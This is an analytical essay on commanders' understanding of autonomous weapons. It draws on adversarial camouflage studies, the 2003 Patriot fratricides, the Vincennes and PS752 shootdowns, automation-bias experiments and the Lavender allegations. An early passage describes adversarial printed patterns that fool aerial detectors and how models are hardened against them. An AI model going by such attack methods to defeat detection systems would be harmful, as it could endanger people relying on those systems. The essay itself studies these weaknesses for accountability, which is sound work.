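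This raised mean average precision on real photographs by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. For multi-spectral camouflage, which hides a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, the researchers had to adapt the image generator with real examples, and even then precision rose by only 4.4 points. Developers can therefore prepare software for deceptions they know about, if they can produce suitable pictures, but the enemy may invent new ones.

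Some deceptions exploit the network itself and would not fool a person. In experiments reported in *ARMOR* (2026), a printed pattern reduced an aerial detector's confidence to 0.01. Training the detector to resist such patterns raised its confidence to 0.75. In a further test with motion blur, the hardened detector resisted the attack but did worse than ordinary detectors when there was no pattern, so this kind of protection can reduce performance in normal use.

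Deception also weakens predictions based on test results. Testers can estimate future errors from 300 error-free trials if future conditions resemble the trials, but an enemy who finds a weakness will exploit it repeatedly. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the other wartime dangers, and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

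### After a software update

A commander might learn all this about a weapon and then receive a new version of its software. The new version may perform better overall but worse at the task at hand.

Liezenga and colleagues' results show how this can happen. After they retrained their detectors on civilian drone pictures, one detector's average precision rose from 17.5 to 27.1 per cent on aerial military pictures but fell from 26.9 to 18.9 per cent on ground-level ones. Its overall score barely changed, from 27.1 to 26.7 per cent. Someone who read only the overall score would not know that a ground unit using this detector would have lost almost a third of its average precision.

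The ICRC holds that states must review a weapon's legality again if a change affects how it selects or engages targets. The commander, as well as the lawyers, needs to know what an update changed, and this is hard when updates are frequent. An army at war will want to respond within days to a new kind of camouflage, and nobody can repeat thousands of trials in that time. The army then has to choose between old software with known weaknesses and new software that testers have barely examined.

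### A checklist

The ICRC's account of what users must understand works as a checklist if each item becomes a set of questions.

| What to understand | Questions for the commander and staff |
|---|---|
| Sensors | What does the weapon measure? At which distances and angles does it still measure this well enough? |
| Target profile | What exactly triggers a strike? What else in this area fits the same pattern? |
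| Error risks | What are the detection and false alarm rates, for which objects, and from how many independent trials? What happens if a component fails? |
| Weather and light | Did the tests include this weather, season, time of day and kind of ground? |
| Countermeasures | How does the weapon react to camouflage, decoys, jamming and false signals? Which of these does this enemy use? |

A claim such as "It is 99 per cent accurate" does not answer any of these questions. Every answer should specify the software version it applies to. The commander needs someone on the staff who can tell a useful answer from a useless one, but does not need to understand the mathematics of the network.

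Good answers would often lead the commander to limit the operation. If the developers tested an infrared munition only up to 2.5 kilometres, the staff can plan for it to attack from within that distance. If nobody has tested it in snow, they can wait for a thaw or use another weapon. Commanders can get this kind of knowledge because it is largely a matter of knowing which conditions the tests covered. The questions about what else is in the area and what the enemy will try next are harder, and the manufacturer cannot answer them.

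### Does a commander need to know how the software works?

Some lawyers think a commander cannot know enough about deep learning, however good the test reports are. The legal scholar Joshua Hughes argues in a chapter on target recognition that deep-learning software cannot understand context and that people can hardly follow how it reaches its results, so it may seem to work as intended when it does not. Hughes thinks this hampers the commander who launches the weapon, the operator who supervises it and the lawyer who reviews it. Hughes accepts that the software could comply with the law in some very narrow circumstances, but would keep it out of fully autonomous weapons unless it can understand context and explain its results.

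The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons rests partly on the worry that commanders cannot see how a system recognizes targets. The usual reply is that measured reliability in stated conditions is enough. Corn's argument about "compliance confidence" is a version of this reply, since commanders cannot see how a soldier reaches a decision either. Doctors likewise prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have established what the drugs do and to whom. Nor does software have to be safe because engineers can read it line by line, as Patriot batteries showed when they shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

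This reply is right that a commander doesn't need an explanation of the network's inner workings. A reliable false alarm rate for the local traffic would be useful at a command post, but an account of 7 million numbers would not. A template library can also be transparent and still recognize targets poorly.

But the MSTAR results reveal a weakness in the reply and support Hughes's point that a good score can conceal a bad method. The score of 99 per cent was measured correctly, and the testers had stated the vehicles and the radar angles. They could easily have left out the ground under the vehicles, because a person can recognise a tank without knowing which field it is in. With an opaque system, nobody can be sure which test conditions need to be stated.

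Shaya, however, exposed the bad method without reading the network, by removing the vehicle and testing again. Reviewers could demand similar tests for any weapon, such as blanking out the target, moving it to a different background, changing the angle or covering it with a net. A weapon that still identifies a tank after the tank has been removed should fail. Such tests make measured reliability much more trustworthy, though they find only the shortcuts that somebody thought to look for.

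How much testing leaves unknown depends on the setting. For a gun that fires at fast, low objects approaching a ship, the list of relevant conditions is fairly short, and testers can cover most of it. For a munition that searches farmland for trucks, the list has no obvious end, so the claim that nobody can know the system well enough is much stronger. In either case, a commander in the field cannot run the missing tests and depends on what other people tested and recorded, and on whether anyone explained it.

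## Whether training gives commanders that knowledge

In the first weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The accidents are unusually good evidence on training because official inquiries examined what the crews had learned about the system's mistakes. The Patriot is a ground-based defence against missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks threats, but an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

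### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a radar symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired a missile, which killed both men in the Tornado.

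The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. The Patriot's software, which classified objects partly by their flight path, had worked as designed. But its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, and they were so broad that a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

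The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board described this crew as fully trained but listed training as a contributing factor in the accident. The training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms.

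Better training alone might not have saved the Tornado. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery lacked the codes for a simpler type of IFF query that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had incomplete information about the airspace. Knowing about false alarms would have given the crew a reason to doubt the symbol, but they would still have had few ways to check it within a minute.

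US Central Command's own investigation found no negligence because the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This finding is awkward for anyone who makes proper training a condition of lawful use, because an official could truthfully have certified that the operators who shot down the jet had completed their training.

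### The F/A-18

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the second accident. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s and later led the Army's efforts to make Patriot operators more vigilant.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but a launcher could not fire until someone returned it to "ready". Then radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, who oversaw several batteries from battalion level, ordered the launchers to ready.

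The director meant only to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired an interceptor. Its onboard seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18.

This accident is more instructive for commanders than the first. The tactical director had activated an autonomous weapon without realising it. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure what the order would do. Commanders had introduced the standby rule as a safeguard, but it also meant that a routine-sounding order could launch a missile. The director needed to know, and remember, which order would let the weapon fire in its current mode, and knowledge about error rates would not have helped.

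### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board found that the largely automatic procedures, and the training to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for this war.

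As with the proportion of tanks among vehicles on a road, the ratio affects what share of alarms are false. Suppose the software mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile and never missed a real missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. An operator who had learned only that the software was 99.99 per cent accurate would probably not expect so many. In the war itself, by Hawley's count, two of the Patriots' eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft.

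People in the military already knew about some of the weaknesses. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted IFF system had performed badly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it. A 1992 paper by Hawley had warned against the Army's growing reliance on automatic mode. After the war, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation said the paper had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in Iraq.

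Hawley traces the reliance on automatic mode to the Patriot's history. Engineers had adapted the Patriot from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft would be in the way. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in the 1980s, it advised against using automatic mode. The system's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 changed attitudes, and the Army then assigned less experienced crews and gave them less training. The Army had assumed that a more automated system needs less expertise, but Hawley argues that it often needs more.

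After the second accident, the Air Force, which controlled the batteries' operations, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The Army later increased oversight of decisions to engage. It also began teaching trainees to question the system's classifications and having them practise on incidents like those of 2003.

Hawley considered these changes incomplete. As of 2017, courses were not much longer, and crew members still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. The Army may have improved its training since then, but this record shows that a known weakness can last long after an official inquiry.

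### How the Army and Navy teach similar systems

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compares how the US Army uses Patriot with how the US Navy uses Aegis. Aegis defends ships in much the same way as Patriot defends ground forces, so many of the differences in how the services use them come from doctrine and training.

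| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Can it fire automatically? | Yes, unless a person halts it | Yes, unless a person halts it |
| Usual practice | Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a radar track |
| Emphasis in training | Rote drills, speed and trust in the system | Possible equipment faults, continual learning and the crew's own responsibility |
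| Best-known failure | Two allied aircraft in 2003 | An Iranian airliner in 1988 |

The airliner was Iran Air Flight 655, which the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down during a fight with Iranian vessels, killing nearly 300 people. According to the CSET study, Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The passengers might have survived if the crew had trusted Aegis more.

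The comparison rests on too few accidents to prove that the Navy trains people better. The Navy manual that CSET quotes also dates from 1991, so it cannot show what the Vincennes crew had learned three years earlier. The manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction, but it also requires crews to assume a contact is an enemy if it gives no correct reply and time is short. A Patriot crew following that instruction would have fired at the Tornado too. Teaching people that a device can fail helps only if they have another way to check and enough time to use it.

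### Experiments on trust in software

Accidents cannot show how common automation bias is, because nobody investigates the occasions when a crew was right to trust or doubt its equipment. In experiments, researchers can count both the correct decisions and the mistaken ones.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they made ten identifications, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and the instructions described it as either extensively tested or still in testing. Its advice was randomly set to be right or wrong.

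People who knew the least about AI changed their answer on its advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by a technology but not enough to see its limits. If they are right, a short introductory course could make an officer more likely to rely too much on AI.

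That is a plausible warning, but the experiment did not test a training course. It compared different people and counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice identifications right, barely better than guessing, so had good reason to want advice. The upper end of the curve is also uncertain because only 25 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

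Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants had enough information to check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

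The cadets also took testing into account, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them. The comparable civilians hardly responded to either the testing or the type of adviser. The cadets' response is encouraging because a commander who reads a test report needs to react the same way.

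Whether training caused the difference is less clear. West Point selects its students, and the cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77 per cent of practice answers correct compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. In addition, the civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge they cannot prove that the academy's teaching made the difference.

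The researchers also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in roughly 44 and 45 per cent of rounds. These figures are hard to interpret because they may count some people as rejecting the advice when their first answer already agreed with it. The number of rounds analysed is about what one would expect if the researchers had included every easier round with AI advice.

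Military personnel can also trust software too little. *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a realistic replica of a targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

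A researcher writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes what appears to be the same work. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but this difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researcher found no automation bias and warned against relying too heavily on one study.

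In some situations, the software may make hardly any difference. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people had to decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. Software that labelled objects on the screen had no significant effect in fairly simple scenes, where participants were confident in what they could see for themselves. A Patriot crew, by contrast, could see only what the system displayed.

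More senior officers also seem to place conditions on trusting AI. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that technical, operational and oversight considerations all shaped their trust in AI for strategic decisions. But the study measured attitudes, and an officer who gives careful answers in a survey may still accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny when tired.

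In these experiments, people's trust in a system depended on what they had heard about it, what was at stake and whether they could check its output. The results therefore do not support a general claim that soldiers trust machines too much. Since the Army had taught Patriot crews to trust their system, it is reasonable to think that teaching can also make people more careful. But no participant in these experiments had to activate a weapon that would later choose its own targets. A commander who activates such a weapon sees no recommendation about a particular object, and is more likely to go wrong by trusting an incomplete test report.

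### What armed forces require

Published rules focus more on providing training than on what officers must be able to do afterwards. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires the armed services to certify operators' training, but neither the directive nor the Political Declaration on military AI specifies minimum training hours or a test that commanders must pass.

West Point teaches all its cadets some skills in working with AI. That is a good foundation for a future lieutenant, but it does not qualify anyone to use a particular weapon. An officer could understand neural networks well and still not know which setting lets a launcher fire.

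Australia's defence force teaches a standard package on military ethics across all its services, according to Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues. Such teaching may affect whether officers hold back when in doubt, but they cannot learn from it that a sensor confuses two kinds of truck.

In 2015, two Dutch government advisory bodies defined an autonomous weapon as one that people deploy knowing that they cannot stop an attack once it has begun. Knowledge before launch is especially important with such a weapon because the commander cannot correct a misunderstanding later.

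*Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025), a master's thesis based on policy documents and eleven interviews, found that the Dutch army builds the law of war and clear responsibilities deeply into its culture. It also found weaknesses in the legal review of autonomous weapons, in the delegation of targeting decisions to them, and in reviews after their use. The sample is small, but the findings suggest that good general training in the law leaves important gaps.

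Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards for users, with requalification where the technology requires it. Such standards would be better than certifying attendance if they measured performance. A written exam might show that the tactical director in 2003 knew about automatic mode, but only practice could show whether the director would remember it after a missile warning.

### Classrooms, simulators and updates

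Classroom teaching can cover the facts about a particular weapon. Patriot crews could have learned that the criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to include a descending aircraft, and that the lack of an IFF reply might mean a broken transponder. A course could also include the arithmetic of false alarms, using estimates of traffic in the area of operations. But people may fail to recall facts under stress if they have never had to use them.

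In a simulator, instructors can make the software fail on purpose. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If the simulated software is always right, trainees learn to stop checking it, so instructors need to introduce false tracks, broken transponders and lost communications without warning.

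They also need to include cases where the software is right and hesitation is dangerous. Hawley points out that operators who control an automated system too closely can be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack. The aim is to teach crews when to trust the system, so training also fails if it leaves them doubting every alarm.

Simulators are also limited because the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene are, in Hawley's view, the hardest to train for. The Army's tests after 2003 support this view. Instructors should vary the failures and let trainees work out what has gone wrong, since replaying a famous accident mainly prepares a crew for that accident.

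Commanders need different exercises from operators. An operator supervising a system at a screen has to stay alert through what a general quoted by Hawley called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." A commander who sends out a loitering munition makes the main decision before any alarm. Devitt recommends that commanders work with a system in simulations, exercises and trials until they know how it operates, before they sign an advance control directive.

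One useful exercise would give an officer a map, a deadline and a test report that doesn't cover the local terrain. The officer would decide whether to launch the weapon and what limits to set on it, and a simulator would then run it against traffic the instructors had kept hidden. After twenty runs, the officer would have seen more consequences of decisions made in advance than a real campaign is likely to provide. But the results would depend on how accurately the simulator modeled the sensor, and an unrealistic simulator could make the officer overconfident.

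Software updates can make earlier training out of date. The CSET study gives the example of Tesla, which recalled two million cars in December 2023 because the controls on its Autosteer function might not prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla sent out new software with a written summary that drivers could ignore, and provided no training. The following April, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into Autosteer and the update. An army would make the same mistake if it updated a weapon's recognition software and gave the unit using it only a page of notes.

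Full retraining after every small correction would keep units out of action for too long. A sensible rule would require full retraining when an update changes what the weapon may strike, the conditions in which it makes errors, or what a command does. A briefing might be enough for smaller changes. Applying this rule requires finding out what the update changed, which an overall accuracy score may not show.

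### What a tactical commander can leave to others

Hawley believes that operators often need deep knowledge of a complex system, including how its control software determines what it does. But the knowledge missing in 2003 was about the system's behaviour, namely what it would classify as a missile and when it would fire.

Much of the remaining work can go to specialists or into the design of the weapon. One possible division is as follows.

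| Matter | What the tactical commander should know | What others can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Modes and orders | Which action lets the weapon fire, and how to stop it | A control that requires separate confirmation before automatic firing |
| Target profile | What triggers a strike, and what looks similar in this area | Technical advisers who narrow the profile to this enemy's equipment |
| Errors | Whether the tests covered these conditions, and about how many alarms will be false here | Analysts who estimate traffic and calculate the rates |
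| Law | Which facts would make a strike unlawful | A legal adviser who has seen the same test results |
| Time and area | Why the limits are where they are, and what could make them unsafe | A weapon that stops when it reaches either limit |
| Updates | What has changed since the last practice | A clear notice and, if necessary, a new qualification test |

Some of these protections should not depend on the commander. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to an enemy's tricks are design problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. It recommends certification before the government awards a contract. Early certification would be fairer to operators than expecting them to compensate for a bad design within a minute.

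The loss of the Tornado shows why certification cannot replace local knowledge. Broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles might seem reasonable to an official who does not know where the Patriot will be used. Someone in Kuwait still had to compare those criteria with the missiles Iraq actually had and the flight paths of friendly aircraft. A technical adviser could have done this before the war, giving the crew a better system without requiring them to learn anything new.

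The commander must still understand enough to use the advice. In Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, argues that military training should cover both the weapon and the environment where soldiers will use it. For example, a commander can let an analyst calculate the false alarm rate, but has to notice that a market has reopened and the traffic estimate is now wrong.

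It is realistic to expect this much of an officer who regularly uses one type of weapon, practises with it and can reach a technical adviser. It is much less realistic for a junior officer who receives several new systems in a year and has no specialist to consult. The Patriot battery in Kuwait had only a relayed radio link to its headquarters. A unit in that position needs a weapon with narrow limits already set, or a higher headquarters with the necessary staff has to decide whether to activate the weapon.

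## Whether restraint holds under operational pressure

An officer who knows a weapon's limits may still use it outside them. Little is public about how commanders decide to activate autonomous weapons in combat, so most of the evidence on restraint comes from decisions about whether to fire other weapons.

### How pressure acts

Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* reviews psychological research on soldiers identifying targets. When time is short, people must process the same information faster, and they do it less well. Lack of sleep harms attention, reaction time and awareness of the situation. Heat makes soldiers worse at estimating time and reading maps. The threat of injury does the most damage. People notice less, hold less in memory and stick rigidly to what they are already doing. Some begin to act without checking the consequences, which psychologists call "ballistic" decision-making.

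Expectations also distort what soldiers see. A gunner who expects the enemy looks for details that confirm an unknown vehicle is hostile. In one set of experiments, people who held a gun were more likely to think that others were holding guns too.

Trabucco and Heller describe a case from Afghanistan in which several of these errors coincided. American soldiers saw people cutting grass in an area where the enemy had attacked before. The soldiers mistook the sickles for guns. They also assumed the people were men because none wore headscarves, but the women were using their scarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one and wounded four, all between 6 and 17 years old.

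A commander who launches a loitering munition may have hours to decide, so the pressure comes from things other than time. Superiors want results, and the staff may have gone two nights without sleep. Headquarters may also have loosened the rules after a recent loss, so that actions that needed special permission a week ago no longer do.

Commanders may also fear that an enemy who accepts no limits will win. Governments have the same fear. Heller quotes Vladimir Putin's remark in 2017 that whoever leads in artificial intelligence will rule the world. The fear can be reasonable in battle, since a unit that waits to identify a target more reliably may lose vehicles to one that does not wait. But under Additional Protocol I, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians.

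### USS Vincennes, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared, and flew towards the ship. The crew took it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes.

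| | What the tapes recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Only a type of code that all aircraft can send, including airliners | A military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Height | Climbing all the way, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Descending fast in the last half minute |
| Course | Inside a civilian airway 20 nautical miles wide, about three miles from its centre | Off the normal route and moving into position to attack |

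The ship's equipment picked up replies from a chosen distance. The misidentification began when the operator left it set to the airfield's distance for about 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The reply he received probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, carried to the ship by unusual atmospheric conditions, but he attributed it to the airliner. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the ship's combat centre challenged the identification.

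The reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from a sailor whose own screen showed the aircraft climbing. By then he was convinced it was an F-14, and by the end he was shouting. Navy doctors suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously alter what they perceive to fit what they already believe. The investigators also thought he might have mistaken the aircraft's distance, which was falling, for its altitude.

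The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed on the reports without checking them, because he trusted people he had worked with. A glance at his console would have shown the climb. The captain could not easily notice the error because the large displays he was watching could not show height in real time.

The crew detected the aircraft seven minutes and five seconds before the captain decided to fire. He had known for about three minutes and 40 seconds that it might be a threat, but he was occupied with the gunboats for most of that time and made his final decision in less than a minute. One of the ship's two guns had failed, and the ship was turning so sharply at 30 knots that equipment fell in the combat centre.

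The crew of the USS Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack before they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988. Iraqi missiles had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake the year before, and the Navy had then reminded its captains that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot first. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. The airliner had also left 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable.

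Captain Will Rogers showed some restraint. He had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles if the aircraft did not turn away, but at that distance he waited because it was emitting no radar signals, even though his air-defence adviser asked to engage. Waiting helps if someone uses the time to check the information, but nobody did so during the extra minute. Warnings to the aircraft went unanswered, and Rogers received false reports that it was descending.

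The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer system. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that better information would have changed the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

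Crowe was defending his service, but his argument makes the case more worrying. If he was right, a calm crew that read its screens correctly might also have fired, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield during a battle and did not answer. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported Crowe's explanation that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" that the aircraft was not joining the attack. Rogers was waiting for proof that the aircraft was not military, which reverses the usual duty to verify that a target is military.

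The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* reports that the crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, identified the aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. Unlike the Vincennes, the Sides was not exchanging fire with gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading straight for it, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of stress from that of position.

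The inquiry recommended no disciplinary action. Crist issued a private letter of censure to the air-defence adviser, but the secretary of defense had it withdrawn.

### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, 2020

At about two in the morning on 8 January 2020, Iran launched some 22 ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that American troops used. It expected the United States to strike back, so it put its air defences on highest alert and moved mobile missile units around Tehran. But it left the airspace over the city open. Just after six, one of those units fired two missiles at a Boeing 737 that had taken off from Tehran's international airport, killing all 176 people aboard.

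The Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that the crew of a Russian-made Tor-M1 missile unit had not properly realigned its direction system after the unit changed position. An aircraft approaching from the airport in the southeast therefore appeared to be coming from the southwest, the direction of Iraq, and the operator classed it as a threat.

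| Time after detection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 seconds | The operator tried to report the target to the coordination centre, but the message did not get through |
| 45 seconds | Having received no answer, he fired |
| 75 seconds | He saw the target still flying and fired again |

The operator could not reach the coordination centre and so received no order to fire. A rule required operators to hold fire in that situation, but the operator ignored it and fired.

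An Iranian general, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said that the soldier took the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. The official timeline suggests that he had somewhat longer, with about 20 seconds between the failed message and the first missile and another 30 before the second. Hajizadeh also said that units had received over the network several warnings that night of incoming cruise missiles, and that "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire". An operator in that state may have felt that he had only ten seconds.

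The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) rejects the explanation that one soldier's mistakes caused the disaster. Canadian investigators drew on classified intelligence but had no access to the crash site or the witnesses. They accept that the direction system was probably misaligned by 105 degrees, as Iran's final report states (the earlier Iranian report gives 107). They also found nothing to contradict Iran's statement that the operator fired without permission.

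But the Canadians ask why nobody caught the misalignment earlier. Iran says that it arose when the unit moved 100 metres shortly before five, and that the unit was on standby until five minutes before flight 752 took off. The Canadians doubt that the unit was on standby, because an army on its highest alert would be unlikely to leave a missile unit inactive for an hour. Even on Iran's account, four airliners left the airport between the move and flight 752's departure. If the unit was tracking them, each would have appeared in the wrong place, and the command centre should have noticed.

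Senior officials had also relied on a single precaution for departing flights, requiring the military to approve each one before it started its engines. The military approved flight 752 about 20 minutes before shooting it down. Either the missile unit never received that information or the operator did not connect it with the object on his screen.

The Canadians obtained unconfirmed information that the operator may have trained others on the system. If so, more training in how to operate it would probably not have saved the aircraft.

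In both shootdowns, a person made the final decision to fire. This counts against the view that human judgement at the moment of attack is the best protection, at least when the person has less than a minute to decide and believes that a missile or fighter is coming. The shootdowns are weaker evidence about a commander who has an afternoon to choose a search area, although Flight 752 is still relevant because the officials who kept the airspace open also had time to think.

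### Lavender and the demand for targets

Reports about the war in Gaza describe pressure to produce large numbers of targets quickly. Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly rates how likely people are to belong to an armed group, supports decisions but does not fire weapons. Most public information about its use comes from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham.

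Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, that the Lavender system had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects. Abraham's sources also said superiors constantly demanded more targets. According to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt the system's lists, without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence.

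Israel's military, the IDF, disputes this account in a statement to *The Guardian*.

| What Abraham's sources allege | What the IDF answers |
|---|---|
| Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was male | Analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition |
| The army knew that about 10 per cent of the system's identifications were wrong | Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and does not list confirmed operatives whom the army may attack |
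| The army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior operative and over 100 for a senior commander; before the war it had accepted none for low-ranking targets | Commanders assess the expected harm and military advantage of each strike individually and do not attack if the harm would be excessive |
| The army deliberately attacked many suspects at home | The IDF "outright rejects" the claim of any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes |

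The IDF describes what its directives require, while Abraham's sources describe what they say officers did, so the two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. A unit could give each name 20 seconds even with a rule requiring independent examination, and the IDF does not say in its statement how long the examinations took. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

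The accounts conflict more directly on the technology. The IDF says it uses no artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* concludes that Lavender appears to rely on machine learning, with criteria developed by an algorithm. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the IDF's systems. It still finds that the evidence suggests the tools serve speed more than accuracy.

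If the alleged figures are right, a person approved every strike but had no time to find out whether the system was right, so the review could have caught few mistakes. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name can approve 180 in an hour. With an error rate of 10 per cent, about 18 of those approvals would be mistakes, and checking that the target is male would catch only those in which the target was a woman.

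The alleged limits on civilian deaths resemble the values that Schmitt and Thurnher would let a commander set in advance for an autonomous weapon, and they show how much such values might change. Raising the limit from zero to 15 for the same rank of target would be a change of policy, and one order could apply it to thousands of strikes. Headquarters could change an autonomous weapon's settings in the same way.

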